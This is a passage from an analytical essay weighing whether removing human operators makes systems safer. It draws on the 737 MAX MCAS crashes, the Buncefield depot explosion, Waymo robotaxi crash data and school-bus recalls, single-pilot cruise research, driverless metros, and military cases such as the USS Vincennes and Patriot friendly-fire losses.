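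Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it shouldn't. It classified the hazard as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", because it assumed pilots would recognise the problem and correct it at once. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* says Boeing followed American guidance in expecting a response within three seconds.

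Boeing checked its classification with pilots in a simulator, but the test reproduced only the movement of the tail. A false sensor reading also makes the control column shake to warn of a stall, and sets off warnings that the two sides' speed and height readings disagree. The pilots in the simulator had none of these distractions. The NTSB found that the crews on all three Lion Air and Ethiopian flights, including the one that landed safely, did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

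People who want to keep the operator see the case as evidence that a designer can build a fatal error into every aircraft of a type, and that a crew can sometimes overcome it. Without pilots, the same software would probably have crashed the aircraft one flight earlier.

Proponents of removal can reasonably reply that Boeing could justify relying on one sensor because it expected a pilot to deal with the consequences, an assumption the designers of a pilotless aircraft could not make. The correction to MCAS was also fairly simple. Shepardson (2019) reports that MCAS can no longer operate if the sensors differ by 5.5 degrees or more, and that it can act only once unless the problem has been completely resolved. The sensors differed by about 20, 20 and 59 degrees on the three flights, so the new version would have stayed off on all of them. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* notes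 that the aircraft can fly without MCAS, so switching it off is safe when the sensor readings are in doubt.

The reply depends on designers finding every place where they had relied on a pilot. Boeing knew it was relying on pilots here and still misjudged what they would do. Pilots currently handle many other faults by responding to a warning and following a checklist, and the designers of a pilotless airliner would need to replace each of those procedures with an automatic response that works.

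Supporters of joint design can point out that the crews had to work out which of several warnings mattered. The NTSB recommended that aircraft show pilots which action to take first. Better information might have saved both aircraft even without a second sensor, but the pilots would still have had to correct a program that should not have activated.

Investigators disagreed about how much blame the Ethiopian crew deserved. The Ethiopian report gave MCAS as the only probable cause, according to Flightradar24. American and French investigators accepted Boeing's role but thought pilot error had also contributed, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023). Both can be right, since a better response from the crew might have saved the aircraft from a danger Boeing had created.

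### Buncefield

The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the official British account of the accident's causes, describes how a tank overflowed at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London, on 11 December 2005. The depot had an automatic safeguard, but errors by several companies had left it useless.

Tank 912 held up to six million litres and had been filling with petrol since the previous evening. At 3:05 am, the gauge that showed the tank's level in the control room stuck. Its three alarms did not sound because they depended on the same reading, which was too low to trigger them. A separate switch near the top of the tank should then have closed the valves automatically, but it also failed.

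Petrol began to spill from the roof at 5:37 and formed a cloud of vapour about 360 metres across. Tanker drivers and passers-by saw the cloud and warned the staff. Somebody pressed the fire alarm at 6:01, which started a water pump, and a spark from the pump probably set off the explosion. More than 40 people were injured, though nobody died, and the fire burned for five days. Occupational Health & Safety's *Buncefield Report Faults PSM Failures* (2011) puts the damage at more than $1.6 billion.

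The gauge had stuck 14 times since the tank returned to service at the end of August, or about once a week. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle. At other times they called the maintenance contractor, Motherwell Control Systems, which never properly identified the cause. Staff did not record the failures in the site's defect log, so the operations manager did not know how often the gauge stuck.

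Staff tested the switch by raising a lever to simulate a full tank. Afterwards, a padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal, because the switch was disabled if the lever dropped any lower. The lower position was useful only for detecting a nearly empty tank, which nobody needed on Tank 912. The manufacturer, TAV Engineering, did not explain how important the padlock was. Motherwell, which also installed the switch, apparently thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering and left it off. The depot's staff then tested the switch without knowing that the test could leave it disabled.

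In theory, the tank had two independent safeguards, a gauge and a switch. If the gauge failed on one filling in 100 and the switch on one in 1,000, both would fail on one in 100,000. With the switch disabled, the tank would overflow whenever the gauge stuck during a filling and nobody noticed in time.

The supervisors had about two and a half hours to notice that the displayed level had stopped rising, but they had little chance of doing so. Their screen could fully show only one tank at a time, and the display for Tank 912 was behind several others. They had no direct reading of the flow from that pipeline, and nobody told them when it increased from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour shortly before the explosion. They worked 12-hour shifts, sometimes totalling 84 hours a week. The screen had an emergency stop button that nobody had ever connected, and some supervisors did not know this.

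A program could easily have compared the flat reading with the petrol flowing in. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, reports that the gauge system had such a function but that nobody had set it up correctly for Tank 912. According to the British account, only later versions could raise such an alarm. Either way, the site needed more automation or better use of it, which favours removing people.

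The official conclusions also partly support removing operators. They repeat a lesson from an earlier refinery explosion in Texas, that protection against overfilling should not depend on an operator responding to an alarm. But a safeguard that works without operators still needs people to install, test and understand it. It may also sit disabled for months before anyone needs it, whereas a colleague might notice an operator who has fallen asleep.

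After the accident, TAV added a pin that stops the lever from dropping too far. This is more effective than a warning about the padlock would be, because a mechanic can no longer make the error by forgetting. Designers can therefore reduce maintenance errors the same way they reduce operators' errors.

### When copies fail together

Drivers mostly make their errors separately, but copies of one program can all make the same error at the same time. Suppose 1,000 drivers each have a 1% chance of making an error in some situation, and their errors are independent. The average number of errors is:

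1,000 × 0.01 = 10

Fewer than one in 500 repetitions would produce more than 20 errors. The chance that all 1,000 drivers err together is 0.01 to the power of 1,000, which is practically zero.

Now replace the drivers with 1,000 copies of a program that has the same 1% chance of error, and suppose that the copies share their errors perfectly. Either none of them fails or all of them do:

0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10

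The average is the same, but there is now a 1% chance of 1,000 failures at once. Hospitals in a large city could probably treat the victims of 10 crashes in a morning, but not the victims of 1,000.

Real drivers and programs fall between these extremes. Drivers face the same fog, ice and misleading signs, and operators have the same training. The crews at Three Mile Island and Davis-Besse, for example, both interfered with the emergency pumps. Copies of a program, though, usually run in different situations. Every 737 MAX had the flaw in MCAS, but it caused a crash only when a sensor also gave a false reading, and the two crashes were 132 days apart.

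Many copies of a program will fail at once only if they share a trigger as well as a fault. Ariane 5's main and backup guidance units ran the same program, and both shut down within a fraction of a second of each other after receiving values it could not handle. A faulty update or a false satellite signal could trigger the same fault across a whole fleet.

Engineers use a simple formula to estimate how much shared faults weaken a backup. If each of two safeguards fails with probability p, and a share β (beta) of those failures affects both, then:

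chance that both fail ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If each of two safeguards fails on 1% of occasions and no failures are shared, both fail together once in 10,000 occasions. If 10% of failures are shared, both fail together about once in 925. Adding a third identical safeguard barely helps, because shared failures still disable all three about once in 1,000 occasions.

Designers can reduce β by using different kinds of sensor or programs written by different teams. The benefit is limited because different people tend to make mistakes in the same places. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programs written separately to the same specification and ran each one on a million test cases. The programs failed on the same cases much more often than they would have if their errors were independent. At Buncefield, the gauge and the switch used different equipment, but Motherwell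 was responsible for both, and the same managers failed to check either.

### Correcting every copy

Engineers can also correct a fault in every identical copy, as Airbus did after Qantas 72. A designer can spend months on a decision, ask colleagues to review it and test it in a simulator, while the crew of Air France 447 had less than five minutes to respond.

Extra time helps most against slips and lapses, since a reviewer or a test can catch a mistyped number or a forgotten step. It helps less against mistakes, because the reviewers may share the wrong assumption behind them. Boeing made the same assumptions about pilots when it assessed the flight controls of all its models, and the regulator's guidance allowed them. Another review by the same people would probably have approved MCAS again. Testing in realistic conditions, with all the warnings sounding, might have exposed the problem.

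How much harm a known fault does before engineers correct it depends on how quickly they act:

expected accidents = number of machines × accidents per machine per year × years until the correction

If a fleet has 10,000 machines and the fault causes one accident in every 1,000 years of use, the fleet will have 10 accidents a year. About one accident will happen if every machine is corrected within a month, and 20 if the correction takes two years, but none will happen if the machines are taken out of service.

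After the Lion Air crash, the American regulator told pilots more about how to handle a false sensor reading, but the MAX kept flying with the original MCAS, and a second one crashed four months later. Regulators then grounded the aircraft, which removed the danger long before the fix was ready. The Washington Times (2020) reports that the American review took 20 months, after which Boeing still had to update software and computers on each aircraft and pilots had to train in simulators. Airlines could ground the MAX because they had other aircraft, but a city that relied on a single program to drive all its ambulances and buses could not stop them so easily.

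A correction also has to work without causing new faults. The disputed software fix for driverless cars that passed stopped school buses shows that even a known fault can be hard to correct. Learned models are harder to correct because retraining a model to fix one behaviour may change others, so engineers have to repeat tests the model had already passed. Physical faults have to be repaired on each machine separately. New software can make an aircraft ignore a miscalibrated sensor, but it cannot recalibrate the sensor.

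If corrections are frequent and mostly successful, software that at first causes more accidents than operators can eventually cause fewer in total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that operators cause 40 accidents every year and the software that replaces them causes 60 in its first year. Each year engineers remove half of the existing faults, but new features add enough faults to cause another 10 accidents. The software's yearly totals are then 60, 40, 30 and 25, so after four years it has caused 155 accidents, compared with 160 for the operators. Its yearly total then levels off at about 20, because engineers are adding faults as fast as they remove them. If the new features instead added 25 accidents a year, the yearly total would level off at about 50, and the software would always cause more accidents than the operators.

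## Safety records where operators have been removed or reduced

Driverless taxis now provide real crash data in place of invented numbers. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has carried the public without drivers since 2020, on streets where people also drive. Comparing crashes per mile for driverless and human-driven cars on those streets measures the combined effect of all three terms in the earlier equation. The driverless record already includes any crash that a driver would have prevented, so nobody has to estimate how many crashes drivers prevent.

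### Crashes per mile

The best independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares the crashes of Waymo's driverless cars from July 2021 to December 2024 with those of all drivers in the same urban areas. It excludes freeways, where Waymo did not yet drive without a person in the car, and counts only crashes serious enough that an ordinary driver would report them to the police.

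| Area | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo's crashes per million miles | Human drivers' crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The Austin figure is based on two crashes, too few to support much of a conclusion about that city. The overall reduction is much too large to be due to chance, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. Waymo's rate of crashes that injured someone was 81% lower, at 0.28 per million miles compared with 1.49.

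Waymo did a larger share of its driving in San Francisco than people did, but this hardly affects the overall comparison. If Waymo's cars had crashed at the human rate in each city, they would have had about 192 crashes. They had 64, which is 67% fewer.

Waymo's cars were the striking vehicle in 11 of the 64 crashes, and they rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. Other drivers also rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often, though that difference could be due to chance. Waymo's cars crashed with cyclists slightly more often than human drivers did, but there were only three such crashes.

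In 2020, other IIHS researchers estimated that a car that merely saw better than people and never got drunk or tired would avoid about a third of crashes. Waymo's reduction is twice that, so its cars are probably also avoiding many of the crashes caused by speeding and by misjudging what other drivers will do.

### Which crashes count

The 68% depends on a judgment about which crashes to include. During the study period, federal rules required companies to report almost any contact, even when a driverless car scraped its underside while turning into a car park. Human drivers, by contrast, leave about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes unreported, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

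Teoh and colleagues therefore read the description of every incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. At least two of the three researchers had to agree; otherwise, all three discussed the case. They kept 64 of Waymo's 372 driverless incidents, including 39 rated only "maybe". If they had kept all 372, Waymo's rate would have been 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate, but they would have been comparing every Waymo incident, however minor, with only the more serious human crashes.

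The researchers' decision to leave out 308 Waymo incidents greatly affects the result. For Waymo to match the human rate, at about 203 crashes, they would have to have wrongly dismissed 139 of those incidents, which is unlikely. As a check, they looked for signs of police involvement in the incidents they had dismissed across all companies and found them in 16%. Adding back 16% of Waymo's dismissed incidents would raise its total to about 113, still 44% below the human rate.

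The injury figure has a different weakness, which is that nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty and so had no occupants to injure. Of the 33 occupied cars, 15 were in crashes with an injury or with injuries of unknown severity, compared with 6 of the 31 empty cars. If the empty cars had carried passengers and had the same share of such crashes as the occupied ones, the total would rise from 21 to about 29. Waymo's rate would then be about 66% lower than the human rate on the same definition, instead of 75%.

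Per-mile rates also include the miles a robotaxi drives empty, which people driving their own cars do not drive. If a third of a robotaxi's miles were empty, a 68% reduction per mile would be a 52% reduction per mile driven with a passenger. Ordinary taxis also drive empty, so this correction applies mainly when a robotaxi replaces a private car.

### The road and the average driver

Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Slow traffic makes injuries less severe, but busy city streets produce more crashes per mile, and nobody has published the mileage by speed limit needed to tell which effect is larger.

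The rate for human drivers includes people who were drunk, texting or half asleep. It is the right comparison for a city deciding whether to let robotaxis replace its present drivers, but the wrong one for a bus company with sober, trained professionals. Teoh and colleagues consider both comparisons legitimate and warn that a lower rate than the average driver's doesn't by itself make a car "safe".

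The human rate also covers cars of every age, many without automatic emergency braking, while Waymo's cars are fairly new. A person driving a new car with Waymo's sensors watching for hazards might do much better than the average driver. People who favour designing drivers and cars as one system would want to compare Waymo with that kind of driver, but these data don't allow it.

A more serious limit is that Waymo is the only company that publishes enough mileage for such a comparison. Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, had 41 driverless crashes in the same data that met the researchers' standard, but nobody can calculate its crash rate without its mileage. Cruise stopped driverless service in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. The good record therefore comes from a company that kept operating, and a city that lets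 in a new company has no reason to assume the same result.

### Waymo's own figures

Waymo reports that over 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. Waymo has an interest in these figures, but it takes its crash data from federally required reports and lists which ones it used, so outsiders can check much of the work.

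Waymo adjusts the crash rate for human drivers in two ways. It assumes that people don't report 32% of injury crashes, so it counts about 147 for every 100 in police records. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because a crowded centre has more crashes per mile than a suburb.

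This second adjustment has a large effect in San Francisco, where IIHS found Waymo's smallest clear advantage and Waymo reports its largest reduction in injury crashes, 90%. IIHS found 1.27 human injury crashes per million miles across the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's adjusted figure for the streets it serves is 6.71. Waymo is probably right that central San Francisco is harder to drive in than the area around it, but the fivefold difference shows how much the benchmark can change the result. Still, Waymo's count of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles is 47% below the lower benchmark, with no adjustment for unreported crashes.

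The 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes is based on about 3 crashes, compared with the 58 predicted by Waymo's benchmark. With so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, if the benchmark is right. The count could also rise, because Waymo uses police reports to classify these crashes and marks a case as unknown if it has not yet obtained the report.

There have been too few fatal crashes to tell yet whether Waymo's cars have fewer of them than human drivers do. At the rate in the IIHS data, human drivers would be in about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. Waymo counts deaths and serious injuries together, so at most three of its confirmed cases were fatal. If all three were, the difference from six could easily be due to chance.

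Waymo's advantage varies with the type of crash. Its cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected from the benchmark, and in 7 with pedestrians, compared with 93 expected. They were in 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 expected, and this type now makes up about half of Waymo's injury crashes. A car that drives perfectly can still be hit from behind, so robotaxis cannot bring the number of injury crashes close to zero while people drive the cars around them.

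### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In autumn 2025, schools in Atlanta and Austin reported that Waymo's cars were driving past such buses. NHTSA opened an investigation in October after a Waymo in Atlanta steered around a bus while students were getting off.

Waymo explained the cause in its filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its engineers had programmed the cars not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. This caused no known trouble with school buses until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. After that, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on. The danger came from combining two features that were each sensible alone, much as Perrow described in nuclear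 plants.

Waymo corrected the problem quickly, whereas the correction to TCAS had taken years. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October and installed new software in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The company knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reports that Austin's school district recorded a twentieth violation after Waymo said it had repaired the cars. The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while buses were picking up and dropping off children. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, wrote to ask whether Waymo had done so or planned to.

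An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 shows why new software might not be enough. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up students. The car sent Waymo's remote staff a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

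The agent assisted the car but did not operate it. The wrong answer was a new error, as the earlier equation defines it, because a driver in the car would not have needed to ask anyone in Michigan. But a driver might still have broken the law, since five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo did.

Waymo's safety record reflects both its cars and its remote staff. The federal crash data don't show how often a car received help or whether that help was correct, and they don't distinguish advice from direct control. If the cars rely heavily on advice, their record might get worse as the fleet grows, unless Waymo hires and trains staff at the same pace.

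On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a formal query into whether the recall had worked, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The query covers 2,895 cars. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's finding that "a majority of incidents occurred after" Waymo finished installing the new software. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that Waymo told Reuters it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

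NHTSA has not yet said what caused the later incidents. The new software may have failed, or it may have fixed one fault while others, such as bad answers from remote staff, caused the same behaviour. Either way, engineers can update every copy of the software in two weeks and still need months to correct the behaviour.

These violations don't appear in the crash rates because Waymo's cars had not hit anyone while passing a bus. A driverless fleet can have an excellent crash record and still repeatedly do something that could kill a child. Human drivers also pass stopped buses illegally, so a fair comparison would need the number of violations per stopped bus for both, which nobody seems to have published.

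A Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) summarises the federal findings so far. The girl got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly in front of it. The Waymo, which had been travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her, causing minor injuries. NHTSA is examining the case because it happened during school drop-off, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars nearby. A machine may well brake sooner than a person once a child appears, but a careful driver might already have been going slower than 17 mph.

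### Withdrawing from difficult roads

A company that runs a driverless fleet can respond to a fault by keeping its cars away from places where the fault matters. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that Waymo had no permanent software fix ready but narrowed its whole fleet's operating domain the same day, using weather data and map changes to keep the cars off fast roads that might flood.

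Waymo did the same with freeways, which it had by then begun to use. On 11 April, one of its cars drove past signs closing a ramp in Phoenix and into a construction zone, and on 19 April five did. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars dealt with closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars' software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and resumed it on 25 June with new software.

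Seven cars made the same error in a day, a common-cause failure that separate drivers rarely produce. The cars were also withdrawn from the freeway quickly, which is rarely possible with separate drivers because nobody can order all of them in a region off the freeway until they learn to interpret traffic cones correctly.

However, narrowing the domain makes the comparison with people harder. People still drive on the flooded roads that Waymo avoids, and their crashes there are included in the human crash rate. This probably had little effect on the IIHS result, because only about 5% of the human crashes happened on wet roads. The effect could be larger in a city with long winters. The IIHS figures also don't cover freeways, where there were two rounds of restrictions in the first months.

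### One pilot in the cruise

No airline flies passengers in large jets without pilots, so aviation offers evidence only about having fewer of them. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot sleep during the cruise while the other flies alone, which would allow airlines to fly some long routes with two pilots instead of three or four. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned Dutch and German research institutes to find out whether this would be as safe as having two pilots in the cockpit throughout. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) gives the institutes' answer, which is not an official EASA position.

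European rules already let one pilot fly alone while the other naps in the seat for up to 45 minutes. The napping pilot then has 20 minutes to wake up properly. The proposal would extend the time alone to about two and a half hours and have the other pilot sleep outside the cockpit.

The first of two experiments, in an Airbus A320 simulator, looked at sleep, fatigue and boredom. In 80% of the crews, pilots reported high fatigue during the period with one pilot at the controls. Several believed they had briefly fallen asleep. When an engine caught fire after the second pilot's return, the crews dealt with it as well as they did when nobody had been resting. That is mildly reassuring, but few crews took part, and the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began. The crews also said they found it hard to work as a team again.

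In the second experiment, lone pilots in an A350 simulator faced problems such as a sick passenger and a complicated system failure. Their workload was sometimes high, but it varied greatly between crews. Pilots who called their colleague early had an easier time than those who waited. One pilot chose an unsuitable diversion airport and corrected the mistake only when the other pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together.

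That mistake illustrates the loss of cross-checking, one of three main risks in the study. A program can do some predictable checks, such as whether the crew has entered a valid altitude, but Rutten and colleagues found no technology or procedure that could replace a second pilot's check on every decision.

Another risk is sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, which can last up to 35 minutes. A procedure can forbid a newly woken captain to make decisions for that long, but the pilots in the simulator found this rule hard to obey, and they probably would not obey it in a real emergency. If the cabin lost pressure at 35,000 feet, a sleeping pilot would have perhaps 15 seconds to wake up, understand the problem and put on an oxygen mask.

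The main remaining risk is that the lone pilot becomes incapacitated and nobody notices. In a 1971 study that simulated subtle incapacitation, the other pilot took 90 seconds on average to detect it. No sensor the researchers examined could detect the full range of problems as well as a colleague can. Toilet breaks could also leave the controls unattended, since healthy pilots go a little over two hours between them.

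*Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025), a companion report on flying with a single pilot for the whole flight, says that sudden medical incapacitation is very rare, at up to 0.45 cases per 10 million flight hours. But in a survey of European pilots, respondents noticed a subtly incapacitated colleague about twice in every 1,000 hours. At that rate, a pilot left alone for two and a half hours would be subtly incapacitated about one time in 200. The survey did not define "subtle", and many of the answers probably describe ordinary tiredness, so most such cases would pass without harm.

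The same companion report contains the most striking evidence for a second pilot. American accident data from 1980 to 1989 list 51 cases in which a pilot on a scheduled airline became incapacitated, and the other pilot landed safely every time. In charter and similar flying there were 32 cases, with 32 deaths, all on flights with one pilot. These figures may somewhat exaggerate the contrast, because a charter pilot who felt ill but landed safely might not appear in an accident database. Still, a second pilot was available in all 51 airline cases, and in most of them the aircraft of the time could not have landed by itself.

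Rutten and colleagues concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated", which is different from finding that flying with one pilot in the cruise is less safe. The manufacturers had not disclosed how their planned systems for briefing and monitoring pilots would work, so the researchers could not assess the equipment meant to make up for the missing pilot. Fatal accidents are also too rare for any simulator experiment to measure a change in their rate. The conclusion puts the burden of proof on the manufacturers, which is reasonable given how safe the present arrangement is.

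Safety may fall when an airline removes one pilot during cruise and rise again when a later design removes both, provided that design works. A single pilot in cruise has the boring job of supervising the automation alone, and most of the risks in the study come from depending on that person. An aircraft that could detect its own problems and land without help would not depend on anyone staying awake.

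### Driverless metros

Some metros have carried passengers without drivers for decades. Lille opened a driverless line in 1983, Vancouver followed a few years later, and cities such as Copenhagen and Paris now run them. Staff in a control centre watch the lines, and others can board a train that has broken down.

Driverless trains face hardly any of the perception problems that a driverless car does, because engineers have designed their surroundings to suit them. The trains run on their own tracks, usually in tunnels, on viaducts or behind fences. Many stations have glass screens along the platform, with doors that open only when a train is standing behind them. The signalling system keeps the trains apart, and if a train loses contact with it, the brakes come on automatically.

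In June 2019 a driverless metro train at a terminus in Yokohama set off in the wrong direction and hit the buffers, injuring more than a dozen people. A broken wire had kept the command to change direction from reaching the motors, but the signalling system still treated the train as ready to leave. A driver would probably have noticed at once that the train was moving backwards, and might have braked in time.

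Sound figures isolating the effect of removing metro drivers are hard to find. Driverless lines tend to be newer and to have platform screens, which stop people from falling or jumping onto the track whether or not the train has a driver. Paris converted its oldest line to driverless trains in 2011 and 2012, but it had also just fitted platform screens, so a comparison of injuries before and after would mix the effects of the two changes. Decades of service show that driverless metros can be safe enough for cities to keep building them, but not how much of that safety comes from removing the driver.

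### Operating domains and safe stops

The cases differ in how much of the surroundings engineers control and in whether the machine can simply stop.

| System | What the designers or company control | Whether it can stop safely | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless metro | Tracks, signals, doors and all other trains | Usually | Long service, but no clean comparison |
| Robotaxi on city streets | Where and when it drives, but not other road users | Usually | Far fewer crashes than the average driver |
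| Robotaxi on freeways | Where and when it drives, but traffic is much faster | Less often | Too little so far |
| Airliner with one pilot in the cruise | Its route, but not the weather or how its systems fail | No, it has to reach a runway | Simulators only, with equivalent safety not shown |

Removing operators leads to fewer lost rescues when the machine can stop safely. If it meets a situation its designers never considered, it can stop and wait for someone who can solve the problem. If a machine meets such a situation once in 10,000 hours and stops each time, and one stop in 1,000 leads to an accident, it will have one accident from this cause every 10 million hours. An aircraft that meets such situations just as often has to handle them in flight. Even if it succeeds 99 times out of 100, it will have one accident from this cause every million hours.

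Stopping is not always the right response, though. The Cruise car in San Francisco had already stopped after hitting the pedestrian, and dragged her when it moved again to pull over. A metro train that stops in a smoke-filled tunnel puts its passengers in more danger than one that continues to the next station. Many cars stopping at once can also hold up traffic, as Waymo's did at San Francisco junctions in December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across the city and the cars waited for remote staff to answer.

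Four cases are too few to separate the effect of a controlled environment from that of being able to stop safely, particularly because metros have both. Robotaxis do well among unpredictable drivers and pedestrians, at speeds where braking is usually a good response, which suggests that a company does not need to control everything around a machine. The closest an airliner can come to braking is an automatic emergency landing, like the one near Denver in 2025, and that requires a runway within reach and working engines and controls.

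## Military systems: speed, deception and mistaken attacks

When an air-defence crew is unsure what an approaching object is, it may have only seconds or minutes to decide whether to fire. The crew can hold its fire, much as a robotaxi can brake, but if the object is a missile, the people it is protecting may die. If the crew fires, it may destroy something harmless.

Enemies also try to make it harder to decide whether to fire. If attackers learn that a ship ignores aircraft on civilian routes, they will use those routes. One mistake can kill hundreds of people, but crews get little feedback, since most never fire at a real target and those who do may not know what they hit.

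### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Seven minutes later, two missiles from the ship hit the airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compares the crew's testimony with data recorded by Aegis, the ship's radar and combat-control system.

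Aegis had tracked the airliner correctly. The recordings show it climbing steadily inside a civilian air corridor and sending a civilian identification code, but the crew mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The device that read these codes received them only from a set distance. An operator left it set to the airport's distance for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away from the airport, so it probably picked up the code of a military aircraft on the ground there.

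Less than half a minute before the captain decided to fire, another crew member began reporting that the aircraft was descending, although his own display showed it climbing. The captain's air-warfare adviser passed the report on without checking his own screen. Navy medical specialists suggested that the crew may have experienced "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously distort the evidence to fit. The crew had reason to expect an attack because intelligence had warned of one that weekend, and a year earlier an Iraqi jet had hit the frigate USS Stark and killed 37 sailors.

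The key finding for proponents of removal is that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on Aegis. The system tracked the aircraft correctly, and people introduced the errors between the sensor and the decision.

Admiral William Crowe, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that those errors decided the outcome. Aegis could not identify aircraft types, and its correct data still showed an unknown aircraft that had left a partly military airfield, was heading for the ship and did not answer warnings. An attacker could also have sent a civilian code or hidden in an air corridor. But General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the false report of a descent "may have been pivotal".

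Whether an automatic system would have spared the airliner depends on the rule its designers gave it. The chief investigator, Rear Admiral William Fogarty, proposed telling Iran that American forces would presume an aircraft harmless only if it crossed the Gulf above 25,000 feet. Crist rejected the message, but a cautious naval officer might have written the same rule into such a program. Flight 655 was climbing to 14,000 feet, so a program following that rule would have kept treating it as a possible threat, even with perfect data.

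According to Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, the crew of the nearby frigate USS Sides correctly identified the aircraft as non-hostile seconds before the Vincennes fired. The aircraft was not heading for the Sides, so that crew was presumably under less pressure.

The case also supports designing people and machines as one system. The Vincennes's large screens could not show altitude as it changed, so anyone who doubted the report had to read a number off a small console. Crowe recommended showing on the large screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. An upward arrow there would have contradicted the false report in front of the captain and all his advisers. The Los Angeles Times article *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that the defence secretary promised changes to the displays and psychological testing for operators.

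The crew did not recognize its mistake from seeing the result. It reported shooting down an F-14. Almost eight hours after the attack, the ship's regional commander was still reporting a probable F-14, while noting that an airliner was overdue in Dubai.

### Patriot batteries in Iraq

During the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, crews operating Patriot, a ground-based system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles, believed software that was wrong. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an Army Research Laboratory report, lists 11 engagements by American Patriot units. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles. The other two destroyed a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen.

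Patriot had classified the Tornado as a radar-homing missile and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Earlier tests had revealed such misclassifications, but the developers did not fully correct them and the Army did not train crews to expect them. It taught crews to react quickly and trust the system "without question". The Army admitted in a briefing, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that after 12 years of training mainly for ballistic missiles, some of the skills officers needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied".

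The F/A-18 was lost despite a new precaution. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, describes the incident in *Patriot Wars* (2017). After the loss of the Tornado, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before a battery fired. Then electromagnetic interference made Patriot report a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers to be ready, intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile used its own seeker to search for a target and found the F/A-18.

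Removing these crews would not have saved either aircraft, because the same software would have fired without them. Hawley argues that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. The two losses are therefore evidence against removing people, even though crews were at the controls.

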